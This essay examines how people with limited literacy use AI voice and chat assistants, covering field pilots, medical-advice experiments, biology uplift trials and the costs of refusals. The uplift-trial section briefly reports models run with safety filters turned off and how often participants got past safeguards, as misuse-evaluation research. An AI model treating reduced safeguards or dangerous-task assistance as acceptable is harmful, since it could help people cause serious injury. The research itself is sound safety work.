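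### What people ask chatbots now

Recent chatbot studies have mostly recruited poor people in rural areas. Many such people have limited literacy, but the best-known studies did not select for it.

Moola's *Rural India Is Ready For AI, But Is AI?* describes research by Video Volunteers, which trains villagers to report on their own communities. Researchers interviewed ten of these community journalists and their mentors by phone in six states. The research also covered 37 young women who attended a two-day ChatGPT workshop at a residential college in Telangana. Nobody tested the participants' reading, but college students and people who write video scripts can read. Limited literacy comes up mainly as one possible reason why one of the ten journalists seldom used ChatGPT, and as an earlier obstacle to writing polished scripts.

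None of the students had used ChatGPT on their own before. Groups of three to five shared a computer and started with essays and textbook definitions. Later they asked about polycystic ovaries, diets for "low blood", home remedies, pesticides and the law on domestic violence. A wrong answer about pesticides or remedies could injure someone, but the study recorded only what the students asked about and did not grade the replies.

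Most of the journalists preferred to type in Hindi. They used voice sparingly because it made mistakes and handled dialects poorly, and because typed text was easier to edit. The report still recommends making voice access a priority, which may well be right for people who cannot type, but its evidence comes from people who can.

The largest recent dataset comes from Rwanda. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty, offered recipients of its roughly $1,000 transfers a ChatGPT-based chatbot on WhatsApp. GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026) reports that 832 people sent the chatbot 21,169 messages, voice notes, photos and menu taps between November 2025 and April 2026, or about 25 each. As the charity had expected, people asked about its programme and about small businesses. They also asked why a child coughed at night, what to do about a sick child and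 how to handle conflict with a spouse, and one asked the chatbot, "Who are you that you answer me?"

GiveDirectly does not report how many of the 832 people could read or what share of the 21,169 messages were voice notes. It says that many users with lower literacy rely mainly on voice notes to use the service, and that voice features were often slow or unreliable. The people who most needed speech therefore had the least dependable version of the service. In replies to readers of *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts*, GiveDirectly adds that many recipients had no smartphone before the pilot. Some of their difficulties therefore probably had more to do with the phone than with reading.

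They also faced errors that neither speech nor reading would fix, because the chatbot had much more information about Kigali, the capital, than about the villages. One reader of the forum post asked another chatbot, Claude, a recipient's question about businesses with quick profits, and it suggested poultry. He thought this might be decent advice in many rural places but a huge liability for a family without disease treatment, proper housing for the birds or protection from theft. Such a family would lose only money, but advice about medicines can go wrong in the same way if it assumes there is a clinic nearby.

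Two other projects are more relevant to people with limited literacy. *FormBharo* (2026) presents a voice agent for rural India that fills in forms over the phone, so that a mother could enrol in a public programme by talking, without having to read or install anything. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (2026) describes a field study of 315 people in four Hindi-speaking districts, which the researchers chose partly because few women there can read. Some participants answered a survey through a voice agent, on the web or by phone.

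Both projects involve voice software and people with limited literacy, but the software asks the questions and the person answers. A woman can easily judge whether her own name and age are right, but she is much less able to judge what the software tells her about a medicine. Neither project was designed to study that second situation, and neither covers harmful advice.

### When someone else operates the assistant

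In the Indian survey study, 21 local volunteers each assisted 15 respondents. Such help is typical. Medhi and colleagues drew on interviews with 90 people with limited literacy in India, Kenya, the Philippines and South Africa. They found that families and friends often shared phones and that most successful mobile-banking transactions depended on a human helper.

An intermediary can catch a bad answer before it reaches the person who asked. A daughter who reads the reply on the screen may know that her mother already takes another medicine, or that the clinic the assistant recommends has closed. Community journalists in the Video Volunteers study double-checked what ChatGPT told them about laws and government schemes. They also used it to draft police complaints and applications for neighbours, who would otherwise have had to pay a middleman.

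They also had to take the journalist's word for what the letter said. When a daughter relays a chatbot's answer to her mother, the mother hears it as coming from her daughter, whom she may have good reason to believe. People also shorten what they pass on, so expressions of doubt can get lost, and "it might be safe, but ask a nurse" easily becomes "it's safe". Ordinary Boko Haram fighters also heard chatbot answers secondhand, from their commanders, though those answers carried authority because of the commanders' rank.

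Medhi and colleagues also tested a human operator, with literate health staff reporting patients' symptoms. Staff made mistakes in 4.2% of entries on electronic forms and 4.5% by text message, but made only one mistake in the whole trial when they dictated to an operator who repeated each answer back. An intermediary could similarly read a question back to the person who asked it before the assistant answers. However, the experiment tested how accurately staff entered information, and an operator who accurately repeats an assistant's answer would not correct a wrong dose in it.

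Helping someone while they listen to a voice is surprisingly hard. In the Bangalore experiment, the researchers could point at the pictures when a user got stuck. With the phone service, they heard only the user's half of the conversation, and their hints competed with the recording for the user's attention. A loudspeaker would let them hear both halves, but their hints would still compete with the recording.

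People ask some questions without going through an intermediary. GiveDirectly found that people in close-knit villages valued the chatbot because they could use it privately and without being judged. The students in Telangana likewise asked it about women's health. A person might not want a son or neighbour to hear such a question, and then nobody else is there to notice a bad answer. Shame about reading may have the same effect in rich countries, where adults often hide that they cannot read. By contrast, most of the people Medhi and colleagues interviewed were quite open about it.

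### Listening and remembering

Before comparing speech with keypads, the Pakistani project recorded a native speaker reading health brochures aloud in Sindhi and played the recordings over the phone. According to the National Academies' *Telephone-Based Speech Interfaces for Access to Information by Nonliterate Users*, community health workers preferred listening to reading but had difficulty absorbing long spoken passages, so the researchers made the system more interactive. Later tests with 23 health workers suggested that literate and nonliterate users process spoken information differently. These trials of a phone service did not establish how many steps of an instruction a person at a given reading level can remember.

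A mother with limited literacy might ask a voice assistant how to prepare a drink for a child with diarrhoea. The standard home recipe is a litre of clean water, six level teaspoons of sugar and half a teaspoon of salt. She may remember "six" and "half" but forget which goes with the sugar, and six teaspoons of salt would be dangerous. Someone who can read could write the recipe down or scroll back to it, but she has to ask again, which she will only think to do if she suspects she has mixed up the amounts.

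The older research suggests that a phone could show "6" beside a picture of sugar while the voice speaks, since many people who cannot read do recognise numerals. Medhi and colleagues recommended a similar design, in which the user speaks and the phone responds in pictures. A picture that stays on the screen would also help the daughter trying to help her mother. Designers would have to test the pictures first, because people could misread a drawing of a spoon as the women in Bangalore misread the house.

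In the health part of their work, Medhi and colleagues found that "jaundice" did not translate well into Hindi and that people sometimes recognised the English word more easily. An assistant that translates every medical term may therefore be harder to follow than one that mixes languages as its users do.

Sherwani, Yu and colleagues' *VoicePedia* tested a telephone system for searching Wikipedia. People entered search terms faster by voice than on a smartphone, but took longer to go through the results and the pages. A reader can glance at three search results and notice that one disagrees with the others, but a listener has to hear all three and remember the first while the third is playing.

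Mamta, a senior mentor among the journalists in Moola's study, noticed that ChatGPT wrote a different script when she rephrased the same request, so she asked several times and kept the lines she liked. The same habit could help someone check a dose, because getting a different number after rephrasing the question would be a clear warning. People who cannot read can do this aloud, if they think to ask twice and remember the first number.

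It is uncertain how much of these difficulties comes from limited literacy itself. People who read little have usually had less schooling and less practice with phones, and Medhi and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews could not separate the effects of low literacy from those of inexperience with technology. If inexperience is the bigger cause, the difficulties should shrink as people get used to voice assistants, but if the bigger cause is that people forget what they heard, the difficulties will remain for as long as answers are long and only spoken.

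### Do these users trust AI too readily?

In an essay in the newsletter Union Press, Nandini describes overhearing her domestic worker in India discuss a phone recharge plan in Hindi with a voice program. The worker asked which plan would last the month, checked the answer and said thank you twice. When Nandini told her she had been talking to a program, the worker didn't seem to believe it.

Nandini thinks educated users learned to assume that machines are wrong because they spent years with ones that were bad at talking. She says the first machine that spoke to her domestic worker was fluent, friendly and in the worker's own language, so the worker never had a reason to doubt it. Most people in India went straight to mobile phones without ever having a landline, and people without old habits adopted the new technology faster. Similarly, the domestic worker would lack the habit of distrusting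 machines.

Indians with little education have long dealt with clumsy automated voices. Seven of the 18 people who tried the voice service in Bangalore had already used one before 2011, to top up a phone or choose a caller tune. Some callers in that experiment addressed recordings as "Sir", so people could mistake a machine for a person even without fluent AI.

When the old phone services failed, it was usually because they didn't understand the caller, and rarely because they gave false information. People who grew up with them may have learned to assume that a machine that understands them is working properly. That assumption would be wrong for a chatbot, which can understand a question about medicine and still give the wrong dose.

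The anecdote does not show misplaced trust, because the worker asked twice to be sure and the plan she chose may have been the right one. People can also believe that a voice is human and still doubt what it says, as many do with salesmen. In Rwanda, GiveDirectly says people trusted the chatbot because they knew it was *not* human. But they mainly trusted it not to gossip or judge, and someone can tell a chatbot about their marriage and still ignore its advice.

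People trust an assistant too readily when they accept its wrong answers, since they ask in order to get right answers and accept them. Suppose one person accepts 90% of an assistant's safe answers and 90% of its dangerous ones, while another accepts 50% of each. The first person trusts the assistant more, but neither can tell safe answers from dangerous ones. A survey that asks people how much they trust AI would show the difference in trust but not this shared inability.

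The available measurements are mostly indirect. *Trusting AI to increase productivity?* (Bokun, 2026) analysed 36 survey responses and found that people born and working in the Global South tended to trust AI more than those born and working elsewhere, but were less likely to report clear gains from it. The survey covered productivity in work such as research and software development, so it offers little evidence about people who cannot read. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026) cites earlier work for the claim that people with lower "AI literacy" are less equipped to judge AI critically. AI literacy means understanding how such systems behave, which is separate from being able to read.

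The community journalists, by contrast, found ChatGPT bookish and short of local knowledge, and they checked its claims. They were poor, rural and fairly new to AI, so their caution is evidence against the idea that such users believe whatever they are told. But they could read, and checking facts is part of a journalist's work.

An experiment with Indian farmers bears more directly on judgement, although it did not involve AI. Vashistha and Raza recount that researchers sent seven farming tips to 305 farmers in Gujarat over two weeks, each recorded by both university scientists and other farmers. In interviews the farmers said they preferred the scientists, but in practice they preferred to hear advice in the voices of other farmers. People's stated reasons for trusting advice can therefore be a poor guide to their behaviour, and the speaker's voice matters.

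Developers choose how a voice assistant sounds. In the survey study with 315 people, the researchers consulted local residents about the voice, polite forms of address and dialect before building some versions of their agent. This was considerate design for a survey, but if a medical assistant sounded like a neighbour, people might find both its correct advice and its mistakes more persuasive. The farming experiment compared preferences and did not test whether farmers would notice a false tip in a familiar voice.

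### Blind people and AI-read labels

Blind people also rely on AI to read aloud things they cannot check by eye, and their experience is better documented. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analyse an American Foundation for the Blind survey of American adults. Of the 290 blind or low-vision respondents who used AI to describe images or read print, 21% said an AI mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. "Hurt" covered a wide range of harms, including tax errors, so these figures are not rates of physical injury.

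One participant asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of skin medicine, and it answered, "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The participant noticed the error because tubes don't contain tablets, and now always confirms such information with a person. A more plausible error, such as saying to apply the cream four times a day when the label said twice, would have given the participant no reason to doubt the answer.

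The gap between 21% and 9% is hard to interpret because the two groups used the tools differently. About half of the blind and low-vision users relied on AI descriptions every day, compared with 9% of the sighted users, so they had many more chances to encounter a mistake. They also used the tools for riskier material, such as medical and financial papers. They may have been harmed no more often per label read than the sighted users.

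The survey gives only weak support to the idea that people overrate what they cannot check. Disabled users, including blind users, were somewhat more likely than others to call AI descriptions "mostly accurate" (59% compared with 52%). For automatic captions the pattern reversed, with 50% of disabled users giving that rating compared with 59% of others. If the idea is right, deaf people should overrate captions because they cannot check them by ear, but only 54 of the 527 disabled caption users were deaf or hard of hearing, too few to show whether the idea is right.

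Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Misfitting With AI* that errors in visual assistance tools can be difficult to verify without sight. The blind users interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (2026) generally could not check the AI's descriptions independently, so they treated them cautiously. Checking was easiest when they already knew the subject. One participant caught a wrong measurement this way, though the system had given no sign of uncertainty.

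That finding probably applies to people with limited literacy too. A farmer who cannot read may spot bad advice about sowing at once but accept a wrong dose of an unfamiliar drug. Even sceptical people can be fooled when they know nothing about the subject, and that lack of knowledge is often why they ask.

The comparison fails in other respects. Many blind people read well, in braille or with software that speaks the text on a screen, and can look up a second source in seconds. Many have also used robotic screen-reading voices for years, so they have the experience of bad machines that Nandini thinks her domestic worker missed. Their caution therefore doesn't tell us how the domestic worker would behave. People who can see but not read have different advantages, because they can tell a tube from a bottle of tablets, recognise the packet the nurse gave them last time and, in many cases, read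 the number printed on it. But they may not know whether the number is the dose, the strength or the price.

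## Whether people act on the answers, and what they would have done without them

An experiment in the winter of 2017–18 has come closest to following a dangerous spoken answer through to a person's behaviour. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) had 54 people put medical problems to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in a university laboratory, then asked them what they would do next. All three assistants have changed so much since then that the error rates are out of date, but the design is still useful because most later tests examine only the assistants' answers.

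### From a spoken answer to a decision

Each participant tried two medication problems and one emergency with each assistant. They read a short scenario, handed it back and kept only a card listing the medical terms. In one scenario, a person with asthma and a nut allergy who takes a blood thinner wants to know which painkiller to use for a headache. Participants had up to five minutes to ask in their own words, as often as they liked. A doctor and a pharmacist then rated each action participants chose on a scale from harmless to fatal. They assumed the worst plausible outcome, including that the person might repeat the action.

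Participants reached a decision in 168 of 394 tasks (43%). In the others they gave up or ran out of time. The judges thought that 49 of the 168 decisions (29%) could have harmed someone, and that 27 of those 49 (16% of all decisions) could have killed someone. As shares of all 394 tasks, the figures drop to 12% and 7%, because people who got nothing usable from the assistant reported no action.

People using Alexa reached no decision in 92% of tasks, so they made only two harmful decisions. Siri usually displayed web pages, which led people to make the most decisions and the most harmful ones (27). Google Assistant had the highest rate of potentially harmful decisions, at about 35% of those people made with it, compared with 27% for Siri.

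None of these percentages measures uptake, the share of dangerous answers that people act on, because the researchers did not count the dangerous answers that participants rejected. Some of the harmful decisions did not follow from a dangerous answer. Bickmore and colleagues analysed 44 of them in detail, and in 19 the assistant had correctly answered what the person asked. One participant wanted to know whether ginseng was safe to take with the blood thinner Coumadin. They asked Alexa to define each one, got two accurate definitions, and concluded that the combination was safe. The judges rated that decision as potentially fatal, though a test of Alexa's definitions alone would have found no error.

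In another case, a participant told Siri about taking the opioid OxyContin for back pain and asked how many drinks were all right that evening. Siri instead set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the participant took this to mean that drinking was fine until ten.

The study measured literacy by testing whether participants could read medical words, and 52 of the 54 scored at the top level. Participants also had to read the scenarios, so the results describe people who read well. Several said they trusted Siri most because it showed their question on the screen and let them choose among websites, but neither feature would help someone who cannot read. Even in this group, one participant acted on only part of a correct reply because the whole reply was too long to take in by ear.

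There are other reasons not to treat 29% as a forecast. The researchers deliberately wrote problems that were too hard for the assistants, and nobody swallowed anything. Participants rated their likelihood of following the assistants' recommendations at a median of four out of seven. The experiment had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the same people would have chosen better by guessing, searching the web or ringing a relative.

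### When the chatbot knows the answer and the user does not

A later study did have a comparison group. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford randomly assigned almost 1,300 members of the public to use one of three chatbots, or whatever they would normally use at home, to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario and what to do about it. Most of the comparison group used a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots. The table shows the results as reported in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* and Lumley's *Medical chatbots* (2026).

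| | Identified the condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, with the full scenario | 95% | 56% |
| People using a chatbot | under 35% | about 44% |
| People using their usual methods | over 40% | no better or worse than with a chatbot |

The chatbots alone did far better than the people who consulted them. People with a chatbot were even slightly worse at naming the condition than people with a search engine. The gap between the chatbots alone and their users was smaller for choosing an action, perhaps because someone can decide to call an ambulance without knowing the name of the illness.

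Much information was lost in the conversations between volunteers and chatbots. Two volunteers given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had started suddenly, and the chatbot correctly advised getting help at once. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the chatbot advised resting in a dark room, which could kill such a patient. Lumley, a biostatistician, points out that doctors learn to ask for details that patients leave out, and that chatbots could learn this too but had not yet.

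Volunteers also sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis. People will presumably ignore some bad advice too, but not necessarily at the same rate. Resting in a dark room is free and takes no effort, while going to hospital may cost a day's wages, so the wrong advice in this example was easier to follow. The chatbot had enough medical knowledge to give the right answer, so a test with complete, well-written questions would have missed the danger.

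The models date from late 2024, and current ones may be better at asking for missing information. But *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, a newer consumer product, treated 51.6% of clear emergencies as less urgent than they were, and 64.8% of problems that people could manage at home as more urgent than they were. That test used written cases and no human users. The accounts of Bean and colleagues' study do not mention speech or a reading test.

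### Whether people follow bad advice as readily as good

In a trial reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed such a problem said they had followed the advice. More than 60% said so even when the suggestion was consequential, time-consuming or hard to reverse.

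In the control group, whose members had only chatted about their hobbies, 59.5% also reported following the chatbot's advice. Some of the 75.6% may therefore reflect how easy most suggestions were to follow, or people's tendency to give researchers the answer they seem to expect.

The advice was also nearly all sound. Before anyone saw the messages, a filter removed the 0.09% that were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these messages. If three-quarters of those people had acted on the advice, that would have been about 17 people, or 0.7% of the sample, and for some the only damage would have been to a career or a friendship. This estimate assumes that people follow harmful advice as readily as other advice, which the trial could not test because the filter removed the harmful messages.

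*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people might act on inaccurate medical answers from AI. In the experiment, 300 people read written answers to medical questions, some from doctors and some from a language model. Four physicians had sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Participants said they were about as inclined to follow the inaccurate answers as the doctors' answers. They were reporting intentions about a stranger's problem, which is weak evidence of what they would do about their own.

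People do reject some advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were much less willing to adopt an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification. A reader or listener can notice a poor argument without knowing the subject, but a wrong dose may come with a good explanation of why children need less than adults.

There is some evidence that spoken advice changes behaviour outside the laboratory. In India, automated phone calls give mothers recorded health information, and *Beyond Listenership* (2025) describes a project in which an AI model picked out the women most likely to benefit from a call by a human. These women listened to more of the recordings and were also more likely to take iron or calcium supplements after giving birth. But people had written the advice, and it was good for the women who followed it, so the study provides little evidence about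 what happens when a machine makes the advice up.

### Uplift trials

Researchers who worry about misuse want to know whether AI helps people do something difficult they could not otherwise have done. They measure this with an uplift trial, which randomly assigns people to work with or without AI and compares how well the two groups perform a set task. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be keener or more capable than those who don't. The group without AI can usually use the ordinary internet, so the uplift, which is the difference between the groups' success rates, measures what AI adds to a web search.

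Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run such trials. Among the difficulties they identify are that the comparison group may not represent what people would really do without AI, and that the participants may not resemble the people the policy is about. The word "uplift" in the trials' name is slightly misleading, since some of them find no uplift.

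*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help for novices in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Of these, 76 had only the internet, and 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters turned off. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

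This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because hardly anyone in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI got further through most of the steps, and when the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

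The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone handle a pipette seems to teach more than a description does. This supports the sceptics' point that voice assistants are competing with videos. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

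AI helped much more in a study where people only had to answer questions on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices' accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% when they also had AI. On one virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts.

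Novices answered correctly 17% of the time with AI and 5% without it, which makes them about 3.4 times as accurate with AI. The headline figure of 4.16 times appears to be an odds ratio, since Zhang and colleagues give an odds-ratio interval for it. Even with AI, novices were wrong more than four times out of five.

The study has other weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Only ten people did the written tests, and they alternated between working with and without AI instead of being assigned at random. On the long virology problem, the most obviously dangerous task, novices did no better with AI (53.4%) than without it (58.2%). The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of AI's advantage, and had accidentally left out part of the question.

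Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The newsletter thinkingaides objects in *Novice Uplift?* that most of the tasks were too harmless to trigger a safeguard. I think this objection is right, and it fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that two of the four models they tested on the long virology problem refused most or all of it.

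The results of the two trials differ so much partly because a novice can copy a chatbot's answer into a form but still lack the manual skill to keep cells alive. For an attacker who needs to make or operate something, the laboratory result is the better guide, although current models are stronger than those of mid-2025.

Everyone in these trials could read. Hong and colleagues accepted only people who could follow written technical instructions in English, and most of them were undergraduates. The ten non-scientists in the other study all had at least some college education. These participants could therefore make nearly full use of a web search. Someone who cannot read the results gets much less from searching, so comparing AI with a web search may understate what a voice assistant adds for them.

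Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of people who can read are able to assemble a piece of equipment using the web, and 60% can do it with an assistant. Among people who cannot read, 10% succeed using whatever videos they can find, and 40% succeed with a voice assistant. The second group has a lower success rate with the assistant, but its uplift is 30 percentage points instead of 10. If only 15% of the second group succeeded with the assistant, because they could not remember a long list of steps, the uplift would be five points, which is less than for people who can read.

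The trials offer slight evidence against the idea that the least capable people gain most. In one of the laboratory tasks, Hong and colleagues found no sign that the effect of AI depended on people's previous experience of biology or their score on a reasoning test. But the groups were small, and the trial admitted only capable readers, so it provides little evidence about anyone else.

### The same assistant against a nurse and a folk remedy

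Uplift trials include an explicit comparison, but discussions of accidental harm often leave it out. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that the title's question can't be answered without one, because the effect of using a chatbot depends on what the person would have done or found without it. In a loneliness experiment he cites, 15 minutes with a chatbot helped about as much as 15 minutes with a stranger online, and more than 15 minutes of YouTube. The choice of comparison can change whether the effect looks good or bad, as well as how large it is.

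In an invented example, a child scalds an arm and the mother, who cannot read, asks a voice assistant what to do. Out of every 1,000 such burns, 50 become infected when mothers follow the assistant's advice, because it is sometimes wrong. The number is 20 when they follow a nurse's advice, and 120 when they pack the burn with toothpaste, as the neighbours recommend.

The assistant causes 30 extra infections per 1,000 burns in a village with a nurse and prevents 70 per 1,000 in a village without one. It gives the same answers in both villages, and a journalist who collected stories of infected burns would find 50 per 1,000 burns in each.

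Most places have a mixture. If a share *s* of mothers would otherwise have gone to the nurse and the rest would have used toothpaste, the number of infections without the assistant is

20*s* + 120(1 − *s*) = 120 − 100*s*

This equals 50 when *s* is 0.7, so the assistant does more harm than good only if more than 70% of its users would otherwise have gone to the nurse. Nobody can find that share by testing the assistant.

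Researchers know little about what voice assistants replace. *CARE-Bench* cites a survey by the health research organisation KFF in which 41% of adults who get health information from AI said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. Without AI, some of them would have seen a doctor and others would have stayed at home. In many places, a folk remedy is a realistic alternative to asking an assistant. In *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (Rani, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), health workers in a poor district of Delhi reported that some women went to a faith healer instead of a clinic for infertility, and that this had led to infections and sometimes deaths.

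The alternatives can also change as people adopt the assistant. If mothers stop visiting the nurse, the clinic may cut her hours, and the alternative to the assistant would then be a home remedy such as toothpaste. Alternatives also matter when assessing misuse, since armed groups already had trainers and manuals.

### The missing experiment

Rani and colleagues also came close to running the experiment this subject most needs. They recruited women through literacy centres in the same district, assigned them at random, and had interviewers ask all the questions aloud. Of the 434 women who completed the study, 350 watched a 12-minute video in which an AI-generated presenter corrected false beliefs about women's health, and the other 84 saw no video. The presenter looked like a local health worker in one version and Western in the other.

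In the study's headline result, the local-looking presenter reduced false beliefs by 30% relative to women who saw no video, but more than half of that gap existed before the women watched anything. On a scale from −1 to +1, where higher scores mean fewer false beliefs, the women without a video scored 0.04. Those who watched the local-looking presenter scored 0.20 beforehand and 0.32 afterwards. This gain of about 0.12 was twice the 0.06 for the Western-looking presenter, and it lasted for the three weeks of the study.

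A synthetic voice and face can change, at least slightly, what women with limited literacy say they believe. But the women could not ask the presenter anything, all the advice was meant to be correct, and the researchers recorded their beliefs but not their actions. In the voice survey in rural India, women did speak to the software, but *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* reports that the researchers decided who got which version partly by what was practical for the local volunteers, so any difference between versions could have come from the volunteers.

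The missing experiment would randomly assign adults with limited literacy to a voice assistant or to their usual sources of help, and record what they do. The usual sources would have to include neighbours and, where available, nurses. A third group could hear a fixed recording of the same advice, which would show whether conversation has any benefit beyond hearing the advice aloud. Including adults who read well would show whether the effects depend on literacy.

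The tasks can be safe stand-ins for dangerous ones. Participants might measure a dose of coloured water for a doll of a given weight, or decide whether two bottles of harmless liquid with invented labels can go into one bucket. The researchers would make the assistant give a wrong answer in, say, one task out of five. They could then easily calculate uptake from what participants did, such as the amount in the measuring cup, rather than from what they said they would do. To study misuse, the researchers could ask people to assemble a harmless device, such as a simple lamp, using either a voice assistant or videos.

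The experiment would not have to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. If 20% of people made a dangerous mistake with their usual help and 30% did with the assistant, that comes to about 290 per group, counting one task per person. Two groups would need about 580 people, somewhat more than completed the study in Delhi.

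The researchers would have to decide whether to allow helpers. In Delhi, only 56% of the women could use a phone unaided, so banning helpers would make the experiment simpler but less realistic. The researchers would also need to explain aloud beforehand that some answers might be wrong, which could make people more careful than usual, and correct every planted error before anyone went home. People may also trust advice from a researcher's phone more than from their own, or take less care with a doll than with a child. The researchers could get some idea of how far the laboratory results carry over to daily life by lending participants the assistant for a month afterwards, without the planted errors, and visiting them each week to ask what they had done with its answers.

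## When a voice assistant should refuse, warn or help

Almost everyone agrees that a voice assistant should not help plan an attack, but people disagree about honest questions with risky answers, such as how much medicine to give a child. Some want assistants to refuse more of these questions when the user cannot check the answer. Others, including people who build voice services for poor communities, say refusals do the most harm where users have no doctor, leaflet or search engine to turn to instead.

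Both sides can be right about the same parent. Suppose a safe answer leaves her better off than a refusal would by an amount *B*, and a dangerous answer leaves her worse off by *H*. If a share *d* of the assistant's answers are dangerous, answering is better on average when (1 − *d*) × *B* is greater than *d* × *H*, which means

*d* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

Suppose a parent reads well and lives near a clinic, and let *B* be 1 and *H* be 20 (all values here are invented). The assistant should answer her if fewer than about 5% of its answers are dangerous. A parent who cannot read is less likely to catch a mistake, which might double *H* and lower the limit to about 2%. But if she also lives a day's walk from the clinic, a safe answer is worth more to her, and raising *B* to 5 raises the limit to about 11%, higher than for the parent who can read.

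People who want more refusals focus on *H*, and the builders focus on *B*. People also disagree about how to establish *d*. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* argues that voice agents that recommend treatments need randomised trials, while usability tests may be enough for those that provide general health education.

### ASHABot and the cost of "I don't know"

India has nearly a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), village volunteers with a few weeks of training who advise on pregnancy, vaccination and childcare. The non-profit Khushi Baby and Microsoft Research built them ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot that takes typed or spoken questions in Hindi.

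ASHABot, described by Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024), declines to answer when it lacks a source, not because a subject sounds dangerous. The software searches a collection of government guidelines and training manuals that doctors have checked, and GPT-4 writes a reply from what it finds. If it finds nothing relevant, it says it doesn't know and sends the question to several nurse-midwives, who normally supervise the ASHAs. It passes on their answer once at least three of them agree.

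Before the launch, testers asked it 374 questions. It declined to answer 75 of them, and the testers judged nine of the other 299 answers (3%) inaccurate. Three of the nine errors came from discrepancies in the official documents, including inconsistent doses. Two doctors who reviewed separate sets of answers gave average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%. These figures only roughly indicate *d*, because an inaccurate answer is not necessarily dangerous.

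Twenty ASHAs then had access to the chatbot for 107 days in 2024 and sent 1,761 messages, 470 of them spoken. Their supervisors had sometimes scolded them for not knowing basic things, so many valued a place to ask in private. One, working in a noisy crowd, had mixed up two babies' vaccines. ASHABot told her she could give the missed vaccines the following month. Without that answer, she said, she would have kept going back to the babies' homes to make sure they were well. A refusal would have left her making those repeated visits, though a cautious doctor might have preferred her to make at least one.

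The study also shows what people do after a refusal. ASHABot replied "I don't know" to 264 clinical questions, and the nurse-midwives reached agreement on only 19. Their answers took about 59 hours on average, by which time the ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* says answers come back "within hours". An ASHA who had given infants too much iron syrup asked a health officer, who reassured her. Another, who wanted a list of hospitals offering free treatment, sent her patients to the two she already knew. A third, who had asked about exercise in pregnancy, gave up.

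The same evidence partly supports people who want more refusals. The ASHAs checked the chatbot's answers less and less as they came to trust it, even though trainers had told them it could be wrong. When it disagreed with a supervisor, they were more inclined to believe the chatbot, partly because its welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry. Microsoft describes one case in which a woman who was not pregnant had missed her period for two months, and the chatbot's answer gave an ASHA the confidence to say there was nothing to worry about. That may have been right, but some causes of missed periods need treatment, and Microsoft doesn't mention an examination.

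The evidence from ASHABot also applies imperfectly to people with limited literacy. Of the 18 ASHAs whom Ramjee and colleagues interviewed, 15 had completed at least twelfth grade, although some found it hard to type or read Hindi. The ASHAs act as intermediaries, often playing spoken answers to patients. The researchers studied the chatbot's accuracy and how the ASHAs used it, but not whether patients understood the answers or came to harm.

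### Chatbots for reproductive health

Other services reach women and girls directly. Disha Didi, a WhatsApp chatbot from the Ipas Development Foundation, serves mostly rural and semi-rural girls and young women in four Indian states, according to IDR, an Indian publication on social issues. Users ask about periods, contraception, infections and pregnancy, often because they are too embarrassed to ask at home or in school. They tap through menus in Hindi or Bengali, so they need to be able to read but not write. Health educators reviewed the answers, drawing on nearly 20,000 real questions.

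Girls used so many words for menstruation that the developers could not keep up, and the chatbot often gave wrong responses. Ipas first had counsellors pick up unresolved questions by chat, but girls had often left by the time a counsellor came online. It now runs a telephone helpline from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m.

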